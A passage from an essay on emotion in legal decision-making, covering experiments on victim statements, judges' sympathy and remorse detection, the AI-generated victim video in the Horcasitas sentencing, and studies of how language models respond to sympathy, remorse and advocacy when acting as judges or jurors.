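Much of this disagreement is about blame, and facts about emotion would not resolve it. Powell's reasoning implies that the robber should not serve longer because this cashier, unlike most, could not face going back to work, while Rehnquist's would allow the longer sentence. Anyone who designs a sentencing program or judges its performance would have to choose between these views.

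But both opinions also depend on predictions about jurors. Powell expected family statements to inflame jurors, while Rehnquist trusted them to use the statements sensibly.

### What victims' statements do to jurors

Experiments mostly support Powell's prediction. James Luginbuhl and Michael Burkhead (1995) had students read about a murder trial and choose a sentence. About half of those given a victim impact statement voted for death, compared with about a fifth of those who weren't. Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise (2011), in *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, showed people eligible for jury service a video of a real sentencing trial and randomly chose who would see the victim evidence. Those who saw it felt angrier at the offender and more sympathetic to the victim and family, and they were more likely to choose death. Sympathy and empathy accounted for part of the effect.

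A supporter of *Payne* can reply that these jurors responded to relevant evidence, as jurors should. That reply is harder to make to an experiment by Narina Nuñez and colleagues (2017), which varied the emotion in the statement. Angry statements made death sentences more likely, but sad ones did not. An angry widow has not lost more than a sad one, so if her anger leads jurors to choose death, they are responding to her manner when only the harm was supposed to influence them.

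Evidence from real trials is less alarming. Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells (2003) interviewed jurors who had served in capital cases in South Carolina. Jurors who had heard victim evidence tended to admire the victim more, but the researchers found no significant relation between the evidence and the sentence. Their sample was fairly small, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Real jurors also spend days on a case and argue with one another before they vote, which may reduce some of the anger that researchers measure straight after a video. Victims' statements seem likely to change some sentences, but probably less often than the experiments suggest.

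### What feelings do to judges

Unlike jurors, who are amateurs, a judge who has heard hundreds of victims may have learned to control her feelings. Wistrich and colleagues tested this in six experiments with more than 1,800 American trial judges, on subjects from drug searches to credit card debt. They gave judges the same legal question but varied the details about the person involved.

In one experiment, judges had to decide whether a foreigner who had pasted a fake US visa into his genuine passport had committed forgery under the statute. Some read that he was a hired killer on a mission for a drug cartel, and others that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment. About 60% ruled against the killer and about 44% against the father. The defendant's motive might properly affect his sentence, but it cannot change what "forgery" means. Similarly, a judge who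 liked the robber with the broken pistol might find it easier to conclude that the pistol was not a "firearm".

Wistrich and colleagues explain such results with a common psychological theory. People first form a quick, effortless impression and correct it only if they stop to reason, which they often don't. They answer the easy question of whether they like somebody instead of the hard legal question, a substitution psychologists call the "affect heuristic". In a separate experiment about a war-crimes appeal, federal judges also ruled partly on sympathy.

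The visa experiment had an advantage over most courtrooms because the researchers knew which facts were irrelevant. But it was also artificial, since the judges read a short summary, heard no arguments from lawyers and had no higher court to reverse them. A real case would give them more time to correct a first impression, but they would also see the father in person.

Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, accepts that the experiments are strong evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway a legal ruling, but she objects to having to choose between emotion and reason. She argues that a general feeling that someone is good or bad is crude, and that the results don't show what more specific emotions do. A judge's anger at a police officer who lied under oath, for instance, might lead her to look more carefully at the rest of his evidence. That seems right, and it leaves Brennan's view of emotion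 largely untested, but it doesn't help a defendant whose judge simply dislikes him.

Feelings that have nothing to do with a case may affect the sentence. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) compared juvenile sentences in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. In the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win, based on betting odds, judges gave young offenders sentences about 35 days longer. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close.

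The increase came from judges who had graduated from that university, and it fell mostly on Black defendants. That pattern makes coincidence less likely, though a study of one team in one state is limited evidence of how much bad moods matter elsewhere. The design avoids the problem of case order in the Israeli parole study, because a football upset on Saturday can hardly affect which teenagers have hearings on Tuesday. There was also no sign that defendants or their lawyers behaved differently after a defeat.

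No theory of punishment can justify those 35 days, and a program whose output doesn't depend on football results would avoid them. The argument for letting judges respond emotionally has to rest on feelings that carry information about the case. The example lawyers mention most often is remorse.

### Can anyone see remorse?

Remorse can take years off a sentence, and in capital cases its apparent absence can lead to a death sentence. Yet a teenager who shrugs and looks at the floor may be sorry, frightened or bored. In *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), Susan Bandes, an American law professor who studies emotion in law, concluded that there was no evidence that anyone can evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom. She found better evidence that race interferes with these evaluations. People also confuse remorse with shame, which may be associated with more reoffending.

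Medication can also hide a defendant's emotions. David Riggins stood trial for murder in Nevada while taking large doses of an antipsychotic drug against his wishes. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such drugs can prevent a defendant from showing remorse or compassion, and that jurors deciding whether to impose a death sentence may give great weight to whether he seems to feel them.

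An insincere apology is a lie, so research on lie detection offers a rough idea of how well judges might detect one. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 participants. People were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

Suppose 200 robbers apologise and half of them mean it. A judge with those success rates would believe 61 of the sincere robbers and 53 of the insincere ones. Of the 114 she believed, about 54% would be sincere, compared with 50% if she had chosen at random. She would also disbelieve 39 of the sincere robbers.

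Most of the lies in this research were trivial ones told by students, and people facing prison may show more signs of lying. A judge can also check a story against the case file. But practice did not seem to help much, since people whose jobs involve detecting lies did about as well as anyone else. Participants also judged lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only watch, which weakens the case for relying on a defendant's face.

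Faked remorse may show signs that judges miss. In *Crocodile Tears*, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2012) filmed people describing things they had really done wrong, sometimes with genuine remorse and sometimes with faked remorse. They analysed nearly 300,000 frames of video and found that people faking remorse showed a wider range of emotions, switched between them more abruptly and hesitated more in their speech. But only 31 people took part, and a judge hears an apology once, at normal speed. Chief Justice Roberts was right that a moment's hesitation might mean something, but a judge could mistake a sign of faked remorse for deep feeling.

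Software could check every frame of a video for signs of emotion, but the results would be useful only if faces reliably reveal emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found the link much weaker than most people assume. Adults scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but in less than a third of cases. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A program that treats every scowl as anger would miss most of the anger and wrongly label some people as angry when they were concentrating on the evidence.

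Other psychologists think this is too pessimistic. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that sixteen facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. That is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But a pattern across millions of videos doesn't reveal what a particular defendant is feeling, especially when he has good reason to control his face.

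Damien Dupré and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial emotion-recognition programs on 937 video clips. The programs had to choose among six emotions, which did not include remorse, and were right between 48% and 62% of the time. Human observers did better overall. The best programs came close to human performance on posed expressions, but accuracy fell on spontaneous ones. Newer software has probably improved on those scores. A harder problem is that the scores only measured agreement with the clips' labels, and nobody has a large collection of apologies labelled by whether the offender was really sorry.

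Language models have done better with written descriptions. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six of them standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as how someone in a given situation would feel or could best respond. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in earlier studies. These tests have agreed answers and nobody in them is trying to deceive, so a high score doesn't show that a model could distinguish a heartfelt apology from one a lawyer had polished.

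If neither people nor machines can see remorse, it no longer supports the capacity argument, which often uses it as an example. A court would do better to look at what the robber did. He might have returned the money before the police found him, pleaded guilty at the first chance, or written to the cashier when he had nothing to gain. All of that can go into a file, where a judge or a program can read it. The robber may still owe the cashier an apology in person, and she may value it whether or not a judge can verify it.

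### The sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas

Courts now also hear manufactured emotion. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025, at his second trial. At the sentencing hearing on 1 May, ten people spoke for Pelkey. The last was his sister, Stacey Wales, who played a nearly four-minute video in which her dead brother appeared to address the court.

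Wales's husband and his business partner had made the video from a photograph and a recording of Pelkey's voice. Kim (2025) describes in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* how they digitally trimmed his beard and inserted a laugh. Wales wrote the words. She had struggled with her own statement because she had not forgiven Horcasitas, but she felt sure that her brother would have. The figure in the video said it was an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

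Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video. He thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" was genuine and reflected the character that the other speakers had described. But *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that Wales chose not to have the figure say "I forgive you" to Horcasitas, because she thought her brother would have had to make that choice himself. The judge inferred the forgiveness, much as a reader might infer what a character in a novel feels.

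The judge then gave Horcasitas 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Manslaughter can carry up to 21 years, but 10.5 was the most the judge could impose because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors, the facts that would justify a longer term. Horcasitas's total time was still shorter than prosecutors wanted. They had asked for a term of more than two years for endangerment to follow the manslaughter sentence, but the judge let the two run at the same time.

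Jason Lamm, who defended Horcasitas, filed a notice of appeal within hours. He pointed out that the judge had accepted three mitigating factors and found Horcasitas's remorse sincere, but still imposed the maximum. Lamm thought the judge must have used the video to cancel out the mitigation. He had not objected when Wales played it because he had received no warning and thought that victims' wide freedom in such statements gave him no grounds.

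On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new hearing. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court allowed the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own. The state had argued that Wales knew her brother well and that the video matched something he had written. The court replied that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

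The judges compared the video with photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave, used in an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real event. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes the court's conclusion that the judge's reliance on the video made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair", which is the limit *Payne* had left in place 35 years earlier.

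The case is good evidence that an experienced judge can treat synthetic emotion as informative even when he has learned from the video itself that it is synthetic. Before the appeal, one expert told Kim that the video had less influence because a judge, not a jury, had watched it. Lang's remarks and the experiments with judges give reason to doubt that. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales said, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

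The family's purpose was not dishonest. Lawyers had told Wales to give the court a full picture of her brother, and she considers moving people a legitimate way to do that. Several relatives may well have cried during their own statements, which the law allows. That grief was their own, and the judge could take it as evidence of what the killing had done to them. But the calm, forgiving man on the screen was evidence only of what his sister believed about him. She could have stated that belief in her own voice, and the judge would then have known whose opinion he was hearing.

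How the video affected the sentence is much less clear. The judge imposed the longest term he could, although the words in the video leaned toward leniency. The video may have made Pelkey so vivid and likeable that his death seemed worse, or it may have had no effect, and the judge would have imposed 10.5 years after hearing nine other speakers and reading nearly 50 letters. Wales told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, though Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the court's opinion refer to it several times.

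The appeal court acknowledged that it could not tell from the record exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but thought there was "no question it played a role". That was enough for a legal ruling on fairness, but measuring the effect would take an experiment in which many judges sentenced the same offender, some after watching the video, some after hearing Wales read the same words, and some after neither.

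The new hearing will not provide that comparison. Gault reports that Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again, and that Wales is prepared to read the script herself. Lang will still remember the video, and if he gives Horcasitas nine years this time, the 18-month reduction might reflect the video's absence or his wish to avoid a second reversal.

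## How language models respond to sympathy and remorse

Researchers can test language models much as Wistrich and colleagues tested judges, by making a defendant more or less likeable while keeping the legal merits the same. A resulting change in the decisions is a sympathy effect. With a model, they can also run each version of a case dozens of times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

### A war-crimes appeal

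In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges (32 by the original paper's count) 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, once the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army. He had supported a Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding that army's crimes, but the appeal judges overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards them. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the law required such direction.

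The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Half the judges also received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received a ruling that it was essential. Neither ruling was binding, but a judge has good legal reasons to give a precedent some weight and no good legal reason to give any weight to a defendant's conduct after the war.

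The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. In the original analysis, judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, yet their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. For *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who instead followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

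Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. It decided each of the four versions 25 times, which makes 100 runs. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so they first had it summarise them. They mostly report differences between the groups, from which these approximate rates follow:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges upholding the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
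|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

In the first row, sympathy favours acquittal but the precedent favours conviction. GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction all 25 times, while the judges upheld it only about 40% of the time. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o and the students formalists, meaning they decided by legal materials alone. The judges behaved more like realists, who also let morality, policy or the circumstances of a case influence them.

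That description fits the first row better than the rest of the table. The judges treated the two men nearly alike when the precedent favoured acquittal, so almost all of their sympathy effect comes from cases in which it favoured conviction. They were also twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured acquittal as when it favoured conviction, which no theory of judging would predict. Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample explains this. Only 31 judges were spread over four versions, so a few different decisions would have changed the results.

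GPT-4o was not a perfect formalist either. It still upheld 76% of convictions when the precedent favoured acquittal, perhaps because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. Its decisions were also less stable than the 25 out of 25 suggests. When Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with settings meant to reproduce the same answers, 24 of the decisions changed. On the other hand, its reasons always matched its decisions. Three judges had voted to overturn the conviction and then written reasons for upholding it. (The table uses their corrected votes.)

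### Attempts to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like professional judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes for upholding the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its forecast hardly depended on the defendant or the precedent.

They then told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. The model mentioned Horvat's good works but dismissed them, writing in one opinion that they "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". Telling the model to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret made no significant difference.

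The most elaborate attempt used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In Fuller's story, explorers trapped in a cave throw dice to decide which of them the others will kill and eat. After the rescue, five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. Given the article, GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction on appeal, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Applying the realist judge's philosophy, it argued that a stricter test would make it too hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance.

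Posner and Saran see this as a failure to understand realism, because GPT-4o used moral and practical arguments only to defend the existing law. But a realist could sincerely defend the law on those grounds. Someone who cares about the consequences of a ruling has good reason to worry about letting a commander go unpunished for knowingly supplying an army that killed civilians. The prompt shows that GPT-4o's result was hard to change, but not that a realist couldn't make its argument.

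The defendant's character did significantly affect GPT-4o's answers when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. They report that it was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man than that of the unsympathetic one. They describe this as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, but the judges' preference ran the other way. The effect disappeared when they asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was taking part in a social science experiment.

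They attribute GPT-4o's rigidity partly to its training text, in which judges and textbooks usually describe judging as applying rules. Its developers may also have trained it to respect the rule of law. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that a court could not assume an instruction such as "give proper weight to remorse" would work as intended.

### Whether a model that resembles students is a worse judge

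Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. Their main argument is that it decided almost as the students did, and hardly anyone would prefer students to professionals as judges.

Professional judges' greater experience doesn't show that the students' decisions were worse. A medical student might wash her hands more reliably than an experienced surgeon, but that wouldn't make hand-washing bad practice. Professional judges are better than students at many things, such as controlling a trial or noticing that a witness has avoided a question, but the experiment tested none of these. To show that the students' decisions were worse, Posner and Saran would have to show that it was good judging to be lenient to Horvat because of his later conduct, a leniency that Spamann and Klöhn call "bias".

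One possible defense of the judges is that Horvat's remorse hinted that he had never intended the crimes. Posner and Saran raise this possibility but note that no judge gave it as a reason. The judges may also have sensed that the conviction was unjust and been reluctant to say so, but that would not explain why Horvat did better when the precedent was against him.

Other experiments suggest that professional judges are a doubtful standard for machines. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including Brazil, China and Germany. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. They estimated that it was smaller than the effects of irrelevant facts about the defendant and of a randomly varied sentence length used as an "anchor". An arbitrary number should not influence a judge's decision, so the fact that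 experienced judges do something is weak evidence that a machine should do it too.

Judges do not always favour the more sympathetic party. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no sympathy effect among 61 federal judges deciding a dispute about a car accident. GPT-5 later followed the law every time in the same case. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn that lay people usually behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. This is a good reason not to use students to predict judges' decisions, but it doesn't show which group decides better.

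The comparison with students has also become less apt. Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment 14 times, with different models and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Twelve of the 14 results were closer to the students than to the judges, and only GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges. But a model can be closer to the students and still be far from both groups. At the lower temperature, Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding convictions differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by 60. Even its gap from the students was larger than the 21-point gap between the original GPT-4o and the judges.

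Sympathy effects appeared in four of the 14 repetitions, with little pattern. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at one of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one temperature. All four results came from models that could read the whole file, so Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o had removed the subtle signs of character. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they say those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received unaltered.

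In their later paper on GPT-5, Posner and Saran leave open whether models are becoming better or worse judges as they follow the law more strictly. There is a fairly strong case that strictness makes them better judges of Horvat's appeal, because the precedent was relevant and his character was not.

### When remorse is supposed to count

At sentencing, by contrast, the law often makes remorse and character relevant. Horvat's work for reconciliation was irrelevant to what the prosecution had to prove, but a court deciding his sentence could have counted it as mitigation. Wistrich and colleagues explained on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that they tested only rulings of law for this reason.

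Chinese criminal judgments can explicitly treat remorse as a reason for leniency. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well language models draft these judgments, checks whether each draft identifies any circumstances that support leniency, such as confession, remorse, compensation and the victim's forgiveness. A model that ignored all of these would leave out part of the law, even if its sentencing was consistent.

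Suppose a program treated the robber's apology as GPT-4o treated Horvat's regret, by mentioning it and then giving it no weight. That would be correct when deciding whether a broken pistol is a "firearm", but when deciding his sentence, it could make the sentence months longer than if the program gave the apology the weight the law allows. A good system would need to ignore the apology for the first question and weigh it for the second. The war-crimes experiment cannot show whether any model does this, because it tested only one kind of question.

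### Twenty models as jurors

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested what happens when defendants speak for themselves, and introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases. In one, a woman stabbed her partner to death during an argument, after he apparently sent her threatening messages. She tells the jury that he came at her with a bottle, that she was terrified, and that she is "sorry beyond words". GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and the statements. A practising lawyer checked them and flagged 67 cases for rewriting.

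GPT-5.4 also invented twelve jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and 20 models played all of them. Each juror decided each case with and without the defendant's statement, choosing either an acquittal or one charge from a list. A legal expert had scored the severity of every charge, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes. Wu defines the statement effect as the change in that score:

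statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

If a juror would have convicted the woman of a crime scored 9, but chose one scored 6 after reading her statement, the effect is +3. A positive figure means that speaking helped her, and a negative one means that it hurt. These are six of the 20 models:

| Model | Average statement effect | Verdict became more lenient | Verdict became harsher | No change |
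|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

Between 68% and 86% of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model. Some of the changes may have been random, like those Posner and Saran found when they repeated their runs. But random changes should be lenient about as often as they are harsh, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average.

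A harsher verdict after a statement isn't necessarily unfair. The woman's statement is evidence as well as a plea, because explaining why she used the knife means admitting that she used it. Some jurors played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 convicted defendants they would otherwise have acquitted, reasoning that inconsistent statements had damaged the defendants' credibility, as a careful human juror might. A statement could also supply a defence. In a case about a murder weapon, a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a woman after reading that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation.

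Remorse had no consistent effect across models. The lawyer rated how much remorse each statement contained, and Wu estimated how the ratings related to changes in the verdict. DeepSeek V4, Gemini and some GPT models tended to be more lenient after remorseful statements. Grok and a few other GPT models tended to be harsher, often because they took the regret as an admission. About half of the models showed no clear effect.

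The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics mattered more than remorse or emotional appeal. Wu scored the juror's politics and the defendant's likely political appeal from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), then multiplied the two scores. A juror at +3 and a defendant at +4 would score 12, but the score would be −12 if the defendant were at −4. Most models were significantly more lenient when the score was higher. One GPT-5 Mini juror wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant".

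The instructions told the models that their role's background might affect their decision, which makes this result less alarming than it looks. A court would have no reason to tell a model that it was a small-business owner. The finding matters more to lawyers who rehearse trials with simulated juries. For a defendant, it is mainly a warning that the role a court assigns to a model can influence the verdict.

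Wu also asked twelve Americans without legal training to decide 25 of the cases. They changed their verdicts about 30% of the time and became harsher by an average of 0.29 points. Their most common reason was that remorse suggested guilt. On the same 25 cases, the models' shifts ranged from +0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.92 for Qwen3. People, too, can therefore become harsher after a defendant speaks, though twelve participants are too few to show how typical jurors would react.

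The experiment left out much of a real trial. The models read text and could not hear a voice or see a face, though this may matter less than it seems, because people are bad at detecting lies and remorse from a speaker's manner. The lack of deliberation is more serious, since a juror who takes an apology as a confession might change the other jurors' minds or give way to them. A single model also generated the personas, and real conservatives and liberals vary more than a short profile can convey.

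### The effect of one emotional word

A defendant's statement contains facts and arguments as well as feelings, so JuryBench cannot fully separate their effects. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) changed almost nothing except the emotion. They took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, somebody buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a shelter dog. The researchers added a few words so that the buyer felt joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 7.

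Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. For Qwen-3-8B, a small model, the average rise was 1.21 points and the average fall was 1.15. For GPT-5.1 they were only 0.12 and 0.24, and larger models' ratings generally changed less. Remorse, unlike the other negative emotions, made the behaviour seem more acceptable.

They also tested pairs of similar claims, one reasonable and one not. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is the couple's anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to both claims could make a model rate the unreasonable one higher. This happened in 3% or 4% of cases with GPT-5.1, depending on whether the emotion was positive or negative, and in as many as 20% with Llama-3.1-8B.

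The word "remorse" was enough to change the response, even though the puppy's buyer did not apologise to anyone or give the puppy back. This is worrying for a court because any defendant or lawyer can write that word.

Saim and Jiang compared the models with four people, who rated 100 of the situations. On average, the people's ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. The researchers conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but the four disagreed widely. Adding a negative emotion lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. This is too little evidence to say that human judges would be unaffected by added emotion, especially since other experiments have found that judges respond to likeable defendants.

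The results on remorse seem to conflict with JuryBench, where remorse sometimes made verdicts harsher. One possible explanation is that the puppy's buyer had already admitted buying the puppy, so remorse could only make him look better, while in a trial it can also help to prove that the defendant committed the crime. If so, an apology would be safer for the robber, who has pleaded guilty, than for a defendant who still denies the crime.

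### Sympathy for the victim

The wrong done to the cashier might also affect a model's judgment. People tend to think better of someone's character after learning that another person has wronged her, which psychologists call the "virtuous victim" effect. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for this effect, using a story about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but every model gave her a higher moral rating when the classmate broke the iPad. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 for people in earlier research.

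Liu also examined a harmful human bias. In the earlier research, people rated the character of a sexual assault victim lower if she had consented to some intimacy and then withdrawn consent than if she had never consented. The models showed no such penalty, but the evidence is limited. Only the two ChatGPT models answered both versions, and both gave the woman the maximum score of 9 each time, so neither version could have received a higher rating. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer to either version.

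This study was small, with at most ten valid answers per version, and it measured opinions of victims, not sentences for offenders. A model's high opinion of the cashier might not affect the robber's sentence, but it could lengthen it if the model reasoned that robbing a good person is worse. On Justice Powell's view in *Booth*, that would be an error, because the robber had no way of knowing what sort of person the cashier was. Chief Justice Rehnquist's view would not justify the longer sentence either, because it ties the sentence to the harm she suffered, and being a victim does not make her a better person.

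### What a defendant would need to know

A court that adopted a language model would be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much weight to give an apology. Models from the same company can differ on this as much as models from rival companies. In JuryBench, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed on this measure by 0.60 severity points, more than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did. A routine change of model could therefore make a court harsher towards defendants who speak, without any change in legislation.

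Using one model for everybody would not guarantee consistent treatment either. In another of Liu's experiments, models gave ratings from 3 to 9 out of 10 for how likely they were to impose a death sentence. A court could reduce that variation by averaging many runs of each case, but this would not remove a model's general tendency to discount apologies.

None of these experiments measured how many months an apology takes off a sentence. Before adopting a model, a court could measure this by running a few hundred old sentencing files through it twice, once with the apology and once without. It could then replace plain apologies with versions polished by a lawyer to see whether better prose led to a shorter term. Judges would still have to decide how large the reduction should be, but they would know how much the apology changed the model's output. The court would need to repeat the test whenever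 the supplier changed the model.

With access to the model, the robber's lawyer would want to run the same test on his case, removing the apology from the file and checking whether the sentence changed. The written reasons might not show what had influenced the result. In the war-crimes study, the judges never mentioned sympathy. It was also absent from GPT-4o's output when the model took the role of a scholar, even though the defendant's character affected its answers in that role.

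## Can a machine give advocates a fair hearing?

Besides the robber's apology, the court will hear his lawyer and the prosecutor argue about whether the broken pistol counts as a "firearm". Each side is entitled to have the judge consider its arguments before she decides. Lawyers call this the right to be heard, or *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side").

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. New York* (1975) also arose from a robbery case, this one an attempted robbery. Allen Braxton said that the defendant had asked him for money outside his home and swung a knife at him. His testimony differed slightly from his earlier statements about how loudly the defendant had spoken and how often he had swung the knife. There was no jury, and when the defence lawyer asked to address the judge on the facts, the judge replied, "I choose not to hear summations." He found the defendant guilty and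 later sentenced him to up to four years.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this violated the right to a lawyer's help. It accepted that many closing speeches don't change the judge's mind. But some "may correct a premature misjudgment", and the judge can't know which ones until she has heard them. The Court added that the judge's memory might have faded over a weekend break in the trial. A language model with the full transcript would not have that problem, but it could still misjudge a case on first reading.

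A hearing is worth little if nothing said in it could change the result, even though people rate a machine's procedure as fairer when it includes one. The judge must be open to persuasion, but she must also reach her own decision. If she always sides with the better speaker, a defendant's sentence will depend on which lawyer he got. The philosopher Amalia Amaya describes being too easily persuaded as "floppiness and fleetingness" and being too hard to persuade as "rigidity and stubbornness". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, use her description and try to measure where language models fall between the two.

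### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis needed cases in which a good argument could make a difference, so they took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the US federal appeal courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent showed that competent lawyers could answer the question either way.

The language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. The researchers chose them because early tests suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. They ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some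 of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering.

Because an advocate was equally likely to get either side, the merits of the cases could not favour one advocate on average. A judge model unaffected by the quality of the arguments should have sided with each advocate half the time. Persuadability measures the distance from that half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that two advocates won against each other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 out of 100 and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

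A figure of 0.25 is more serious than it looks, because it can mean that swapping the lawyers would have changed which party won in half of all cases. Suppose the stronger advocate wins some cases whichever side he argues, and the merits settle the rest, of which he wins half. To win 75% overall, he must win half of all cases regardless of side (50% plus half of the other 50%).

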